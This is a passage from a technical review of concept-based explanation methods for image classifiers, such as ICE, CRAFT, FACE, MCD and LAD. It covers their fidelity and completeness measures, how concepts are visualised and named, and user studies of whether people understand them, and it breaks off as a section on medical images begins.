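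Label agreement shows little on its own, because two sets of concepts can reproduce the same decisions and still differ greatly in what happens when the top concepts are removed. In the same paper, plain NMF and the language-anchored method both preserved 100% of the labels on the 500 ImageNet classes, to the precision reported, but their deletion scores were 0.507 and 0.902.

### Does it make the head linear?

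Bhusal and colleagues' second theoretical claim is that the KL term leads to "local linearity" in the space of concepts. They mean that a small change in a concept score would change the probabilities almost proportionally, because the term keeps the softmax in a range where it is nearly linear.

The tied example is a counterexample. Suppose the reconstruction is perfect and the divergence is zero. A concept that raises one logit by 0.1 still moves the probability from 50% to 99.3%. The slope of the probability curve at the tie is 12.5, so a linear prediction would be 0.5 + 12.5 × 0.1 = 1.75, which is not a possible probability.

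The KL divergence compares two predictions for each image, and doesn't depend on the slope or curvature of the softmax around them. Those depend on the head, which FACE leaves unchanged. At the last layer, the logits are already linear in the concept scores for any NMF method, with or without the KL term. At an earlier layer, the head's ReLUs stay where they were. The claim therefore fails, although this doesn't affect the measured results.

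### Can supervision hide what the encoder represents?

FACE's concepts reflect both what the encoder represents and what the head uses, whereas plain NMF's reflect only the encoder. Because the number of concepts is limited, a pattern that affects the prediction may displace one that doesn't. Dropping an irrelevant grass concept helps someone who wants to know why the model predicted "St Bernard". But if someone plans to put a new head on the same encoder, the omission could hide a pattern that the new head will use.

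A strong KL term could also distort the concepts that remain, because very different activations can produce the same prediction. With the weights (1, 0, −0.5), the activations (2, 1, 0) and (3, 5, 2) both give a logit of 2. The problem should be greatest when there are few classes. The CelebA classifier has four, and its probabilities depend only on the three differences between their logits. ResNet-34 has 512 channels at its last layer, so the pooled activations could change in 509 independent directions without affecting the divergence. Only the reconstruction term penalises such changes, and on CelebA the KL term had a weight of 100,000. FACE's reconstruction error there was still lower than CRAFT's, so there is no sign that its concepts were further from the activations than usual.

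It is harder to say whether FACE's explanations more accurately identified what the model used. For "grey hair", CRAFT highlighted the hair, ICE the forehead and FACE the facial features. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model relies on the face. The model might do so, since grey hair and wrinkles tend to occur together, but better agreement with its predictions doesn't show which of the three correlated features produced them. Changing the hair colour in the photographs without changing the faces would be a much more direct test.

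*Multi-dimensional concept discovery* raises the concern that penalties that make concepts easier to interpret can make a model look more interpretable than it is. A penalty for disagreement with the model's predictions carries a similar risk, because once the fit optimises fidelity, a high fidelity score partly measures how well the optimisation worked. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* adds that FACE can absorb any direction that matters to the decision, including ones that people can't interpret. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the KL term affects human understanding.

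### Completeness

MCD counts whatever its concepts miss as one more component, so all the contributions add up to the logit. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues build on this relation in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* and note that CRAFT lacks such a relation. To find its concepts, MCD first groups activations that lie close to a common flat subspace, using sparse subspace clustering, which expresses each activation as a mixture of a few others. It then runs PCA within each group and keeps as many directions as the group seems to need. A concept is the whole subspace these directions span.

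The more distinctive idea is a completeness score for the concepts alone. It splits the class weights w into a part that lies within the space spanned by the concepts and a part w⊥ at right angles to it:

η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

If η is 1, the concepts cover every direction that affects the logit. The grass direction (2, 1, 0) and the fur direction (0, 1, 2) span a plane perpendicular to (1, −2, 1). The part of the weights (1, 0, −0.5) outside this plane has a squared length of 0.042, out of a total of 1.25, so η is 0.967.

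Although this score suggests that the concepts are almost complete, the reconstruction's contribution to the logit at position (1, 2, 0) was 25% too high, at 1.25 instead of 1. The score doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the weights and the concepts, and this position lies far outside the plane. Conversely, a set of concepts with a low η can predict very well if real activations hardly ever vary in the missing directions. Measuring completeness in this way therefore doesn't replace measuring fidelity on images.

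On ten ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 trained using an improved procedure, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach an η of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 one-dimensional concepts. The paper labels the PCA version "ICE", although Zhang and colleagues recommend NMF. Its conclusion that MCD is thirty times more concise depends on what counts as one concept. Each MCD concept had about 44 dimensions, so the 4.8 concepts used roughly 210 dimensions in total, more than PCA used. A user has fewer concepts to look at, but each can contain far more variation than a single direction.

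The score also varies a great deal between networks. Five MCD concepts reached 0.89 on a ResNet-50 with the original training but only 0.49 on one with the improved training. Even 30 concepts on the second network covered less than three did on the first. Enough concepts for one classifier may therefore be too few for another, even if the two have the same layers and almost the same accuracy.

Kůr and colleagues define "completeness" as how well the best possible head could recover the original logits from the concept scores. An earlier definition, which they trace to Yeh and colleagues in 2020, uses accuracy on the true labels instead. By that definition, a set of concepts could be complete and still disagree with the model on some images, as long as its new mistakes were offset by corrections of the model's mistakes.

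## Showing, locating and naming a concept

Each concept in ResNet-50 is a direction described by 2,048 numbers that nobody can interpret, even when the concepts reproduce a prediction faithfully. ICE and CRAFT therefore illustrate each concept with images and mark where it occurs in them. A person or another model then has to name the concept.

### Prototypes

ICE averages a concept's scores over the 49 positions of each training image and shows the images with the highest averages, called prototypes. CRAFT shows the highest-scoring crops instead.

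Averaging favours concepts that cover a large area. An image that scores 1 at every position averages 1, while one that scores 10 at two positions averages only 0.41. Small crops reduce this problem, but they don't show which of their contents produced the score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also object that crops impose one size on every concept.

The top few examples may be unrepresentative. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes single channels in words, sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for some of the most interpretable channels. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% well, but the wider samples included some things only slightly related to them, partly because the data set has few pictures of any specific thing. Descriptions of colours fitted the wider samples better. Still, a concept whose prototypes are all wheels may score moderately on many other things, and those scores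 contribute to the logit too.

The choice of collection also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the sentences that most activated one unit of a language model suggested that the unit detected song titles. In a different collection, the top examples had nothing to do with song titles.

ICE and CRAFT usually draw a concept's prototypes from one class. This makes the concept look more coherent than it is, because images of the same class have a lot in common whatever the concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used DINOv2 features to measure how similar the highlighted regions of different images are. For randomly placed highlights, the average similarity was 0.0005 across ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class. Adding images from other classes and from lower score levels would give a fairer impression.

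Zhang and colleagues mention a practical risk too: prototypes drawn from the training set can disclose private images.

### Pictures made to order

Feature visualisation generates a picture instead of searching for one. It starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the response to a direction p. Fel and colleagues maximise

(a · p) × cos(a, p) − R(x)

where a is the activations of the image x and R(x) penalises unnatural images. The dot product rewards strong activations, and the cosine discourages activity in other channels. For the grass direction (2, 1, 0), the activations (4, 2, 0) give 10 × 1 = 10, while (4, 2, 10) give only 10 × 0.41 = 4.1.

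Some such restraint on the image is necessary because, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes, maximising similarity alone often produces fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples. Randomly transforming the image after each step reduces these artefacts. Both papers found that the generated pictures matched the prototypes, but they seem to have judged this by eye.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer could fake these pictures. They trained a classifier to distinguish photographs from visualisations and built it into the Inception-V1 network. The altered units responded normally to photographs, but their visualisations could show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

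Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in the unaltered network. In the first two-thirds of its layers, activations for a class's visualisation were about as similar to those for photographs of that class as activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose in the last third, where ICE and CRAFT usually work, and the test used class outputs instead of NMF directions, so the result may overstate the problem for NMF concepts. They recommend using visualisations only for exploration, alongside real examples. They also argue theoretically that knowing where a function reaches its maximum reveals little about its values elsewhere, which is a reason to be careful with prototypes too.

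### Concept maps

To locate a concept in an image, ICE arranges the concept's 49 scores in a 7 × 7 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. It then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and highlights the areas above 0.5.

Rescaling can make a widespread concept look local. If the scores in an image run from 4 to 5, a position that scores 4.4 becomes 0.4 and disappears from the map, although its score is 88% of the maximum. If the software rescales each image separately, scores from 0 to 0.1 produce the same map as scores from 0 to 10.

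Enlarging the grid smooths the outlines by interpolation but adds no detail. Each cell also depends on more of the image than its own patch. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) points out that the influence of pixels on a cell follows a bell shape, whereas ordinary interpolation colours each pixel using only the nearest cells. Its method spreads each cell's value in a bell shape too. This better shows the area involved, but the concept may occupy only a small part of it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gets finer maps for single channels by tracing their activations back through the layers to the pixels.

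### CRAFT's concept attribution maps

CRAFT has only one score per concept for a whole image, so it has no grid to enlarge. It computes how the score s would change if each pixel changed slightly. By the chain rule, this gradient has two parts:

∂s/∂x = ∂s/∂a · ∂a/∂x

where a is now the pooled activations. Ordinary backpropagation through the encoder gives the second part. The first is harder, because CRAFT has no formula for the scores and finds them with an iterative solver.

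Solving sP = a with the pseudo-inverse of P gives the least-squares scores as a fixed linear function of a, but without the non-negativity constraint, so the earlier position (3, 0, 0) would again get a negative fur score. The fur score's gradient would be (−0.08, 0.17, 0.42), when it should be zero because the correct score stays at zero when the activations change slightly.

Fel and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions instead, which the solution of the constrained problem must satisfy. With P fixed, they are

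(sP − a)Pᵀ − u = 0

s_k u_k = 0 for every concept k

s ≥ 0, u ≥ 0

Each number in u is the slope of the error with respect to one score. If a score is positive, its slope must be zero, because otherwise a small change to the score would reduce the error. If a score is zero, its slope may be positive, because reducing the error would then require a negative score, which isn't allowed. For (3, 0, 0), the scores are (1.2, 0) and the slopes are (0, 1.2).

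These conditions define the scores implicitly. Write the two equations as F(z, a) = 0, where z contains both s and u. When a changes slightly, z has to change in such a way that F stays at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this requirement into a gradient:

∂z/∂a = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

In the example, the slope for fur is 1.2, so the second condition keeps the fur score at zero. The grass score is positive, so its slope must stay at zero, and the first condition becomes 5 ds = 2 da₁ + da₂. The gradient of the grass score is therefore (0.4, 0.2, 0).

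This calculation needs only the final solution and the slopes u. CRAFT's own solver returns u, but scikit-learn's doesn't. The alternative, unrolling, would store every iteration of the solver and backpropagate through all of them. CRAFT also solves the corresponding linear system with the conjugate gradient method instead of computing the inverse matrix.

The theorem does not apply where a score and its slope are both zero. Pure grass, (2, 1, 0), is such a point. Adding a little fur raises the fur score, but subtracting a little leaves it at zero. Real activations have residuals and should rarely land exactly on one of these points.

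Any gradient-based heatmap method can now use a concept score in place of a class logit. CRAFT's examples use Grad-CAM, which weights each channel's grid by its average gradient and adds up the results. In the four-position image, the grass score's gradient is (10, 4, −2)/24, and the map is proportional to 1, 0, 1 and 2, which are the grass scores that ICE would have found directly. The resolution is also the same as ICE's if Grad-CAM runs on the layer that supplied the concepts. The two maps can differ when there are residuals or some scores are zero, but the extra computation seems to add little at the last layer.

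Other methods can produce finer maps by following the gradient back to the pixels, although these gradients are noisy. Methods that cover parts of the image and record how the score changes don't need a gradient, because they only solve for the scores again. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' purpose-built network traces a concept's activation back to the pixels exactly, so the pixels' contributions add up to the activation.

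### Who supplies the words?

NMF returns numbered concepts without names, so a person has to decide that concept 1 is "ski pants". Someone who suspects that a network relies on snow may well see snow in crops that share only a pale background. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label and that this invites confirmation bias. People may also trust explanations too much in general. In *HIVE* (2021), participants who saw explanations tended to believe the model's predictions even when the predictions were wrong.

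Zhang and colleagues asked participants to describe each concept in one or two words of their own. They did not provide a list of labels because an uncertain participant would pick the closest one, making the concept appear clearer than it was.

Automatic naming has the same weakness if it must always return a word. Most methods use CLIP, a model that places images and matching texts close together in a shared space. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) trains a linear classifier on CLIP's representations to separate images that contain a concept from those that don't. It then applies the classifier to 20,000 common English words and names the concept after the highest-scoring word.

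Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to name the concepts in a basketball photograph that their network had classified as volleyball. For each concept, a person picked the best of the tool's top three suggestions. One of these, "jerseys", matched the researchers' own label. But even the best suggestion for a concept they described as a person with a shirt was "rugby", and for one they described as limbs it was "flexible".

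*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) is more cautious, treating the ten labels it generates from a concept's top 100 image patches as a summary, not as the truth. For one concept in portraits, the labels mostly related to hair, but only inspecting the patches suggested that the concept captured the hair's shape and length rather than its colour. *DisParQ* (2026) also names its concepts after training, using the image regions assigned to each.

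### Choosing the words first

In July 2026, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* reversed the order with language-anchored decomposition (LAD), which starts from the words and then looks for directions to match:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, proposes 25 phrases of two or three words for a class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove generic words, the class name and near-duplicates.
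2. CLIP scores every phrase at every position. The software draws a thin red circle at one position and measures the similarity between the marked image and "a photo of" the phrase.
3. These similarities become S and stay fixed. The fit finds only the non-negative directions P that best reconstruct the activations.
4. For a new image, LAD keeps P fixed and computes the scores by non-negative least squares, as ICE does. CLIP is no longer involved.

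Fixing S makes the problem convex, so the solver doesn't get stuck in a poor solution. A different vocabulary would still give different concepts. The fit takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE, but generating the phrases and the CLIP maps takes another 21 seconds.

The table adds insertion and deletion scores to the previous section's comparison of preserved labels. Each cell gives the insertion score followed by the deletion score. Higher is better for both.

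| Method | ImageNet | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 / 0.902 | 0.972 / 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 / 0.939 | 0.925 / 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 / 0.808 | 0.868 / 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 / 0.545 | 0.887 / 0.631 |

LAD was best on insertion and FACE on deletion. On four further networks, each had the higher deletion score on two. LAD's largest lead was on MobileNetV3 (0.946 against 0.781), and FACE's was on ResNeXt-50 (0.961 against 0.867). In medical images, LAD's deletion score was 0.954 for retinal photographs but 0.418 for skin lesions, where the named concepts mostly marked the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin. LAD still beat the other methods on both kinds of image.

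These are good results for a method that can use only directions tied to phrases. It is less clear that the phrases are responsible for them. The paper argues that they are because plain NMF, which learns the scores itself, had a much lower deletion score. But that comparison removes both the phrases and the fixed scores. If CLIP's similarities vary little between positions, every direction may resemble the average activation, and deleting a few such directions would do great damage whatever phrases they were tied to. Running LAD with phrases from an unrelated class would be a much better test.

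The names also may not fit the concepts they label. A phrase describes CLIP's map, but the scores for a new image come from the classifier's activations. The paper shows that the two sets of scores have quite different distributions and takes this as evidence that the classifier, not CLIP, determines which concepts are kept. This is good for fidelity, but the further the scores move from CLIP's map, the less reason there is to keep CLIP's phrase. The paper gives examples where the match looks right, such as "maple neck", which marked the neck of the guitar in several photographs. But in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which tested a different kind of named concept, the map for "grey leg" covered a bird's whole body.

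LAD also prints each concept's share of the reconstruction as a percentage beside its name. This percentage doesn't depend on the head. In the four-position image, grass would get 63% even though it adds nothing to the logit with the class weights (1, −2, 0).

A word missing from the vocabulary can distort the scores of the words that are present. Suppose the vocabulary for the four-position image contains "grass" but not "fur", and CLIP gives grass its correct scores of 1, 0, 1 and 2. The best single direction for grass is then (2, 1.17, 0.33) instead of (2, 1, 0), because it includes some of the fur at position 3. When LAD recomputes the scores, position 2, which is pure fur, gets a grass score of 0.34, so the user sees grass marked where there is none.

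A longer list of phrases doesn't clearly solve this. Going from 10 to 100 phrases raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956, but the reconstruction error fell only from 1.48 to 1.38, and it was higher at 50 phrases than at 10. The model preserved every label at all four sizes tested, so label agreement doesn't show when a word is missing.

As with TCAV, the missing concepts are likely to be the surprising ones. For example, GPT-4o-mini would have to suggest "ski pants" when given the word "shovel". FACE and CRAFT can find a direction for such a concept without a word for it, though a person still has to recognise what the direction represents.

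## Whether people understand the concepts

People still have to make sense of the concepts, whether a method starts from words or from directions. Researchers have tested whether people can recognise further examples of a concept, whether they agree on what to call it, and whether seeing a model's concepts helps them predict what the model will do. Papers use the word "interpretability" for all three, but a concept can pass one test and fail another.

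People can recognise a concept without agreeing on its name. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) tested 72 people. In a sample question, participants had to find the intruder among five pictures. The intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so two people could choose it while having different concepts in mind. The study also asked participants to name concepts in one or two words, which can reveal such a difference.

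### ICE's matching test

Zhang and colleagues tested ICE's concepts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They assigned 157 participants at random to nine groups, one for each combination of three methods (NMF, k-means and PCA) and three settings. In each trial, participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and had to choose the matching concept from five candidates from the same class, each illustrated by five prototypes. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The test used 15 images, after five for practice.

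Participants also described each candidate in one or two words and rated their confidence. To measure agreement, Zhang and colleagues converted the descriptions into word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. They averaged the cosine similarity between participants' vectors. Each cell lists the results for NMF, k-means and PCA, in that order.

| Network and images | Correct matches | Agreement on names | Confidence |
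|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% / 66.3% / 37.8% | 0.59 / 0.56 / 0.52 | 77.7% / 75.6% / 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% / 44.8% / 40.0% | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.49 | 69.3% / 75.1% / 76.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% / 78.6% / 57.0% | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.59 | 79.5% / 75.0% / 61.1% |

People matched NMF's concepts more accurately than PCA's in all three settings (p < 0.001 each time, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good). NMF's lead over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, NMF led by 8.1 points, but p was 0.159 after a correction that triples each p-value to account for the three comparisons. With about 17 people per group, the study could detect only large differences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from k-means,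 which is about the strongest conclusion the data support. The study didn't test ACE itself, because its k-means version clustered activations at single positions instead of ACE's image segments.

The choice of images made the task easier than it would be in real use. ICE extracted ten concepts per class, and the five with the highest weights became the candidates. The test photograph came from the 10% of images that activated the target concept most. Zhang and colleagues chose such images because nobody can identify a tail in a photograph that shows only the front of a dog. This is reasonable, but it means the 74.4% applies to strong examples of a class's most heavily weighted concepts. A user trying to understand one photograph will also encounter concepts with middling scores, which are probably harder to recognise.

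Zhang and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below 20%. Someone who guessed throughout would have a 40% chance of getting fewer than three of the 15 answers right and being excluded. The remaining guessers would average 27%, so 27% is a fairer baseline than 20%. The exclusion is unlikely to explain NMF's lead over PCA, because PCA's participants had the hardest task and removing low scorers probably raised their group's average the most.

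The display may have put PCA at a disadvantage, though. A PCA direction can contrast two things, such as fur and grass, but the prototypes show only the one with positive scores.

### People cannot tell when they are wrong

The confidence ratings are perhaps the most worrying result. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the PCA group matched only 37.8% of the concepts correctly but reported 78.3% confidence, about the same as the NMF group, which was right twice as often. With Inception-V3, the NMF group was the most accurate and the least confident, although the difference in confidence wasn't significant. Birds were the only case where participants had significantly less confidence in PCA than in NMF.

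Participants also rated how well they understood the explanations and how satisfying, sufficient and complete they found them. The only significant difference was on birds, where people were more satisfied with k-means than with PCA. An explanation can therefore feel clear to people who can't use it correctly, so self-reported ratings are weak evidence of understanding.

This also limits what one can conclude from a study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, in which 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of concepts on a five-point scale. The volunteers rated the concepts of a purpose-built network well above the single channels of a comparable network. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point on average. However, the published comparison covers concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. Concepts selected for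 a low first rating tend to get higher ratings the second time anyway, so the highlighting may explain only part of the increase.

### HU-MCD and its rivals

Grobrügge and colleagues set out to make the concepts of MCD, the method that lets each concept span several directions, easier to recognise. Their version, HU-MCD (human-understandable MCD), works on image segments:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines the objects and regions in a picture, divides 400 photographs of a class into segments. HU-MCD ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the image.
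2. The classifier processes each segment together with a mask. After the first convolution, it discards activations that depend only on hidden pixels, so there is no need for ACE's grey filling.
3. The rest follows MCD, with sparse subspace clustering and then PCA, except that the number of concepts is the average number of segments per image.

The first convolution is applied to the whole image so that a segment keeps its outline. If a tyre were instead cut out exactly along its edge and padded with its average colour, it might lose its shape altogether.

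Grobrügge and colleagues modelled their user study on ICE's. The 41 participants each saw concepts from HU-MCD, ACE and MCD for five ImageNet classes. They could choose up to three of the five candidates, or none, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in ICE's study. They also said which candidates they found recognisable and described those in one or two words.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
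|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the other candidates | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions for different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD did significantly better than the other two methods on matching, recognisability and agreement about names. Participants found half of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched fewer than a third correctly, which shows why one measure is not enough. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this gap to the concepts within each class being so similar that people could recognise them individually but not tell them apart.

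The last two rows also show a weakness in how ICE's study measured agreement. Descriptions of the same MCD concept had a similarity of 0.41, but descriptions of different concepts had a similarity of 0.38. People describing a bird will use related words, such as "wing" and "feather", whichever part they mean. Zhang and colleagues didn't report the similarity between descriptions of different concepts, so it's hard to know how much real agreement their 0.70 for birds represents.

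Grobrügge and colleagues credit much of HU-MCD's success to SAM, which learned from outlines made by human annotators. Its segments therefore tend to be things that people already see as units, whether or not they are units for the classifier. The matching score thus partly measures how good SAM is at finding recognisable objects. People can recognise a concept even if it has no connection to the classifier. In ACE's odd-one-out test, they did almost as well on concepts that humans had labelled as on concepts that ACE had found using a network.

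The same concern applies even more to ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues. It asks a language model for phrases that describe a class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation tool to find them in photographs. In a study with 58 participants and almost the same design, people matched 72.1% of ConEx's concepts, 58.5% of ACE's and 34.3% of MCD's. ACE scored almost 16 points higher than in the HU-MCD study, although both studies used ResNet-50 and ImageNet. The choice of classes and participants evidently affects the scores a great deal, so we can't rank methods by scores from separate studies.

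In the ConEx study, people found 62.3% of MCD's concepts recognisable and 49.5% of ACE's, but this 12.8-point gap was not significant (p = 0.35). That is hard to reconcile with the smaller gap between ConEx and MCD, which was 8.2 points and had a p-value of 0.001.

Neither study showed participants concepts from ICE or CRAFT. Elisha and colleagues included ICE in their computed measures, where it generally scored lower than ConEx, but left it out of the human study. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) offers a test that would suit both ICE and CRAFT. After seeing examples of a feature, participants click on the place in a new image where they expect it to appear. In a separate set of questions, they describe the feature in their own words. The paper applied these tests to the features of large vision models such as DINOv3.

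### Do sub-concepts help?

CRAFT's recursion is meant to split an unclear concept into clearer sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine-learning experts, recruited through the researchers' own laboratory and company, and 37 non-experts. In each set of five image crops, participants had to find the one that came from a different concept of the same class. Half of the 30 sets used ordinary concepts and half used sub-concepts.

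| Test | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, ordinary concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.8% (p = 0.18) | 67.0% (p = 0.043) |
| Sub-concept preferred to its parent | 76.1% | 75.0% |

All of the intruder scores are far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the crops within each concept have something visible in common. Recursion helped people find, on average, only a fraction of one additional intruder in 15 sets. The gain was significant only for lay people (p = 0.043), and it would not remain significant after correcting for testing two groups. But both groups improved, so a small real effect is plausible.

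In the second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two it fitted better. About three-quarters of the choices favoured the sub-concept, in both groups of participants. This result is highly statistically significant but not very informative, because a sub-concept is a narrower selection of crops, so its examples should resemble one another more closely whatever the network represents. A photograph of a red parachute would fit better among red parachutes than among parachutes in general, even if the network ignored colour. Comparing sub-concepts with equally narrow groups made by another method would show whether the recursion itself helps.

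### Predicting the classifier

An explanation ought to help people anticipate what a model will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a test of this, which proceeds in three rounds. In each round, participants study five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each. They then see seven new images without explanations and predict the classifier's answers, including its mistakes. The score compares their accuracy with that of people who studied the same images without explanations:

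utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Hiding them during the test matters because a heatmap could otherwise reveal the classifier's prediction. If heatmaps were always red for one class and blue for the other, participants could predict perfectly from the colour without understanding the classifier.

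Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. A control group saw heatmaps of what stands out in a picture, computed without the classifier. These heatmaps had a utility between 0.94 and 1.02, so merely giving people something extra to look at did not help.

The test has three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The researchers trained the classifier on biased photographs, so it relies on the background, such as snow or grass. It is wrong about half of the images shown, so knowing the animals doesn't help.
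- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguishes two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape, a difficult task for people who aren't botanists.
- **Foxes.** An ordinary ResNet-50 distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confuses. It is again wrong about half of the images shown.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people to test six heatmap methods. Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on ACE and CRAFT, with 22 to 32 people per group. They tested CRAFT with and without its concept attribution maps, because ACE has no such maps.

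| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with concept maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT's explanations worked impressively well for huskies and wolves. People who had seen them predicted 94.5% of the classifier's answers on average, compared with 82.5% for Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method, and 61.6% without explanations. Showing where the concepts occurred also helped. But the rule for huskies and wolves is the easiest of the three to put into words, and a user who has seen snow presented as a concept for one of the classes has little left to work out.

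CRAFT's lead on leaves is too small to mean much. Participants who saw CRAFT's explanations averaged 86.1%, and those who saw SmoothGrad, one of the two best heatmap methods, averaged 85.0%. Over the 21 test images, the difference is about a quarter of an image per person. Both groups did clearly better than participants who saw no explanation, who averaged 75.2%.

The comparison was also not fully randomised. Fel and colleagues took the scores for heatmaps and for no explanation from the earlier study and recruited new participants for CRAFT and ACE. A difference between the two sets of participants could easily produce the gap on leaves, but it is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between CRAFT and Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves.

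### Two kinds of fox

On the fox task, people predicted the classifier correctly 52.2% of the time with CRAFT and 59.9% of the time without any explanation. Guessing would give 50%. Only 22 people saw CRAFT's explanations for this task, so it is safer to conclude that CRAFT didn't help than that it did harm. None of the six heatmap methods helped either.

Colin and colleagues suspected that heatmaps failed because they don't show which features the model responds to, such as pointed or round ears. An automatic measure of visual similarity supported this idea. Across the three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in both classes, and in the fox task those regions looked alike for every method.

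CRAFT was designed to supply the missing "what", but it didn't help. This counts against the idea, at least in its simple form, but the result has other possible explanations.

CRAFT may have shown people the wrong kind of concept for this task. It explains each class separately, and two similar animals can have nearly identical concepts, as malamutes and huskies did. Learning that a classifier uses ears to recognise both species of fox doesn't help anyone predict which species it will choose. The contrastive concepts of Herdt and Otero Baguer, or the contrastive importance scores of Visser and colleagues, would be natural to try here.

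Fifteen training images may also have been too few. They are enough to notice a rule about snow, but possibly not a subtle rule about fur, especially when the classifier misclassifies half of them. Or the classifier may have no rule for these images that people could learn. This would fit the second hypothesis in Fel's thesis, that a better display can't make up for how differently models and people reason.

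Whichever explanation is right, the failure matters because the fox test measures whether explanations of some mistakes help people anticipate others. CRAFT's account of the astronaut and the shovel concerns a mistake that had already happened, and there is no evidence yet that CRAFT's explanations help people anticipate other mistakes.

ACE's results show most clearly that people can recognise concepts without understanding the model. In the original study, people almost always found the intruder among ACE's segments. On the fox task, people who had studied ACE's concepts predicted the classifier's output correctly only 47% of the time. The classes and participants differed, but a method can evidently produce coherent groups of pictures that don't help people predict what the model will do.

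Testing more methods in this way is slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) uses a language model in place of human participants. The model receives examples of the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's outputs for new inputs. This makes large comparisons practical, but the results apply to people only if people and language models learn the same things from an explanation.

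### Does fidelity come at the expense of interpretability?

Zhang and colleagues expected some conflict between faithfulness and recognisability, and their results partly support this. PCA, the most faithful of the three methods, had the least recognisable concepts, while k-means, the least faithful, had much more recognisable ones with ResNet-50. NMF did well on both measures, so a better choice of method can avoid much of the conflict.

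Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could use. In practice, the conflict between fidelity and understanding depends on the number of concepts. The small loss of accuracy reported for ICE applies to 30 or more concepts, but participants judged only the five highest-weighted concepts from sets of ten. The good fidelity and the good recognition were therefore measured on different explanations. It is unknown whether people would recognise the twenty-fifth concept of a class, but TraNCE produced many redundant or obscure concepts, which suggests they might not.

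HU-MCD seems to improve both qualities. Besides testing recognition, Grobrügge and colleagues hid concepts in 500 photographs, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster for HU-MCD than for ACE or MCD. However, they plotted it against the share of pixels hidden, which favours a method with tight outlines because it can hide a whole object with fewer pixels. The test also doesn't measure fidelity in ICE's sense.

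Measuring fidelity can't replace testing explanations on people. Colin and colleagues compared the utility of their six heatmap methods with each method's deletion score, a common measure of whether a heatmap marks the pixels that affect the prediction. Across the three tasks, the relationship was weak and possibly negative. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on huskies and leaves, the only two tasks where heatmaps helped. Six methods are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody has made the same comparison for concepts.

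## Validation on medical images

Doctors know far more about medical images than the volunteers in the fox experiment knew about foxes, so medicine ought to be a good place to test concepts. But a medical study can support several quite different claims. Suppose that NMF extracts a concept from a classifier that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and that the concept's map covers the top of the lungs. A study might use it to argue that:

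1. the concept lies where the disease usually lies;
2. it matches a finding that doctors have a name for, such as a cavity;
3. the classifier depends on it;
4. seeing it helps doctors.

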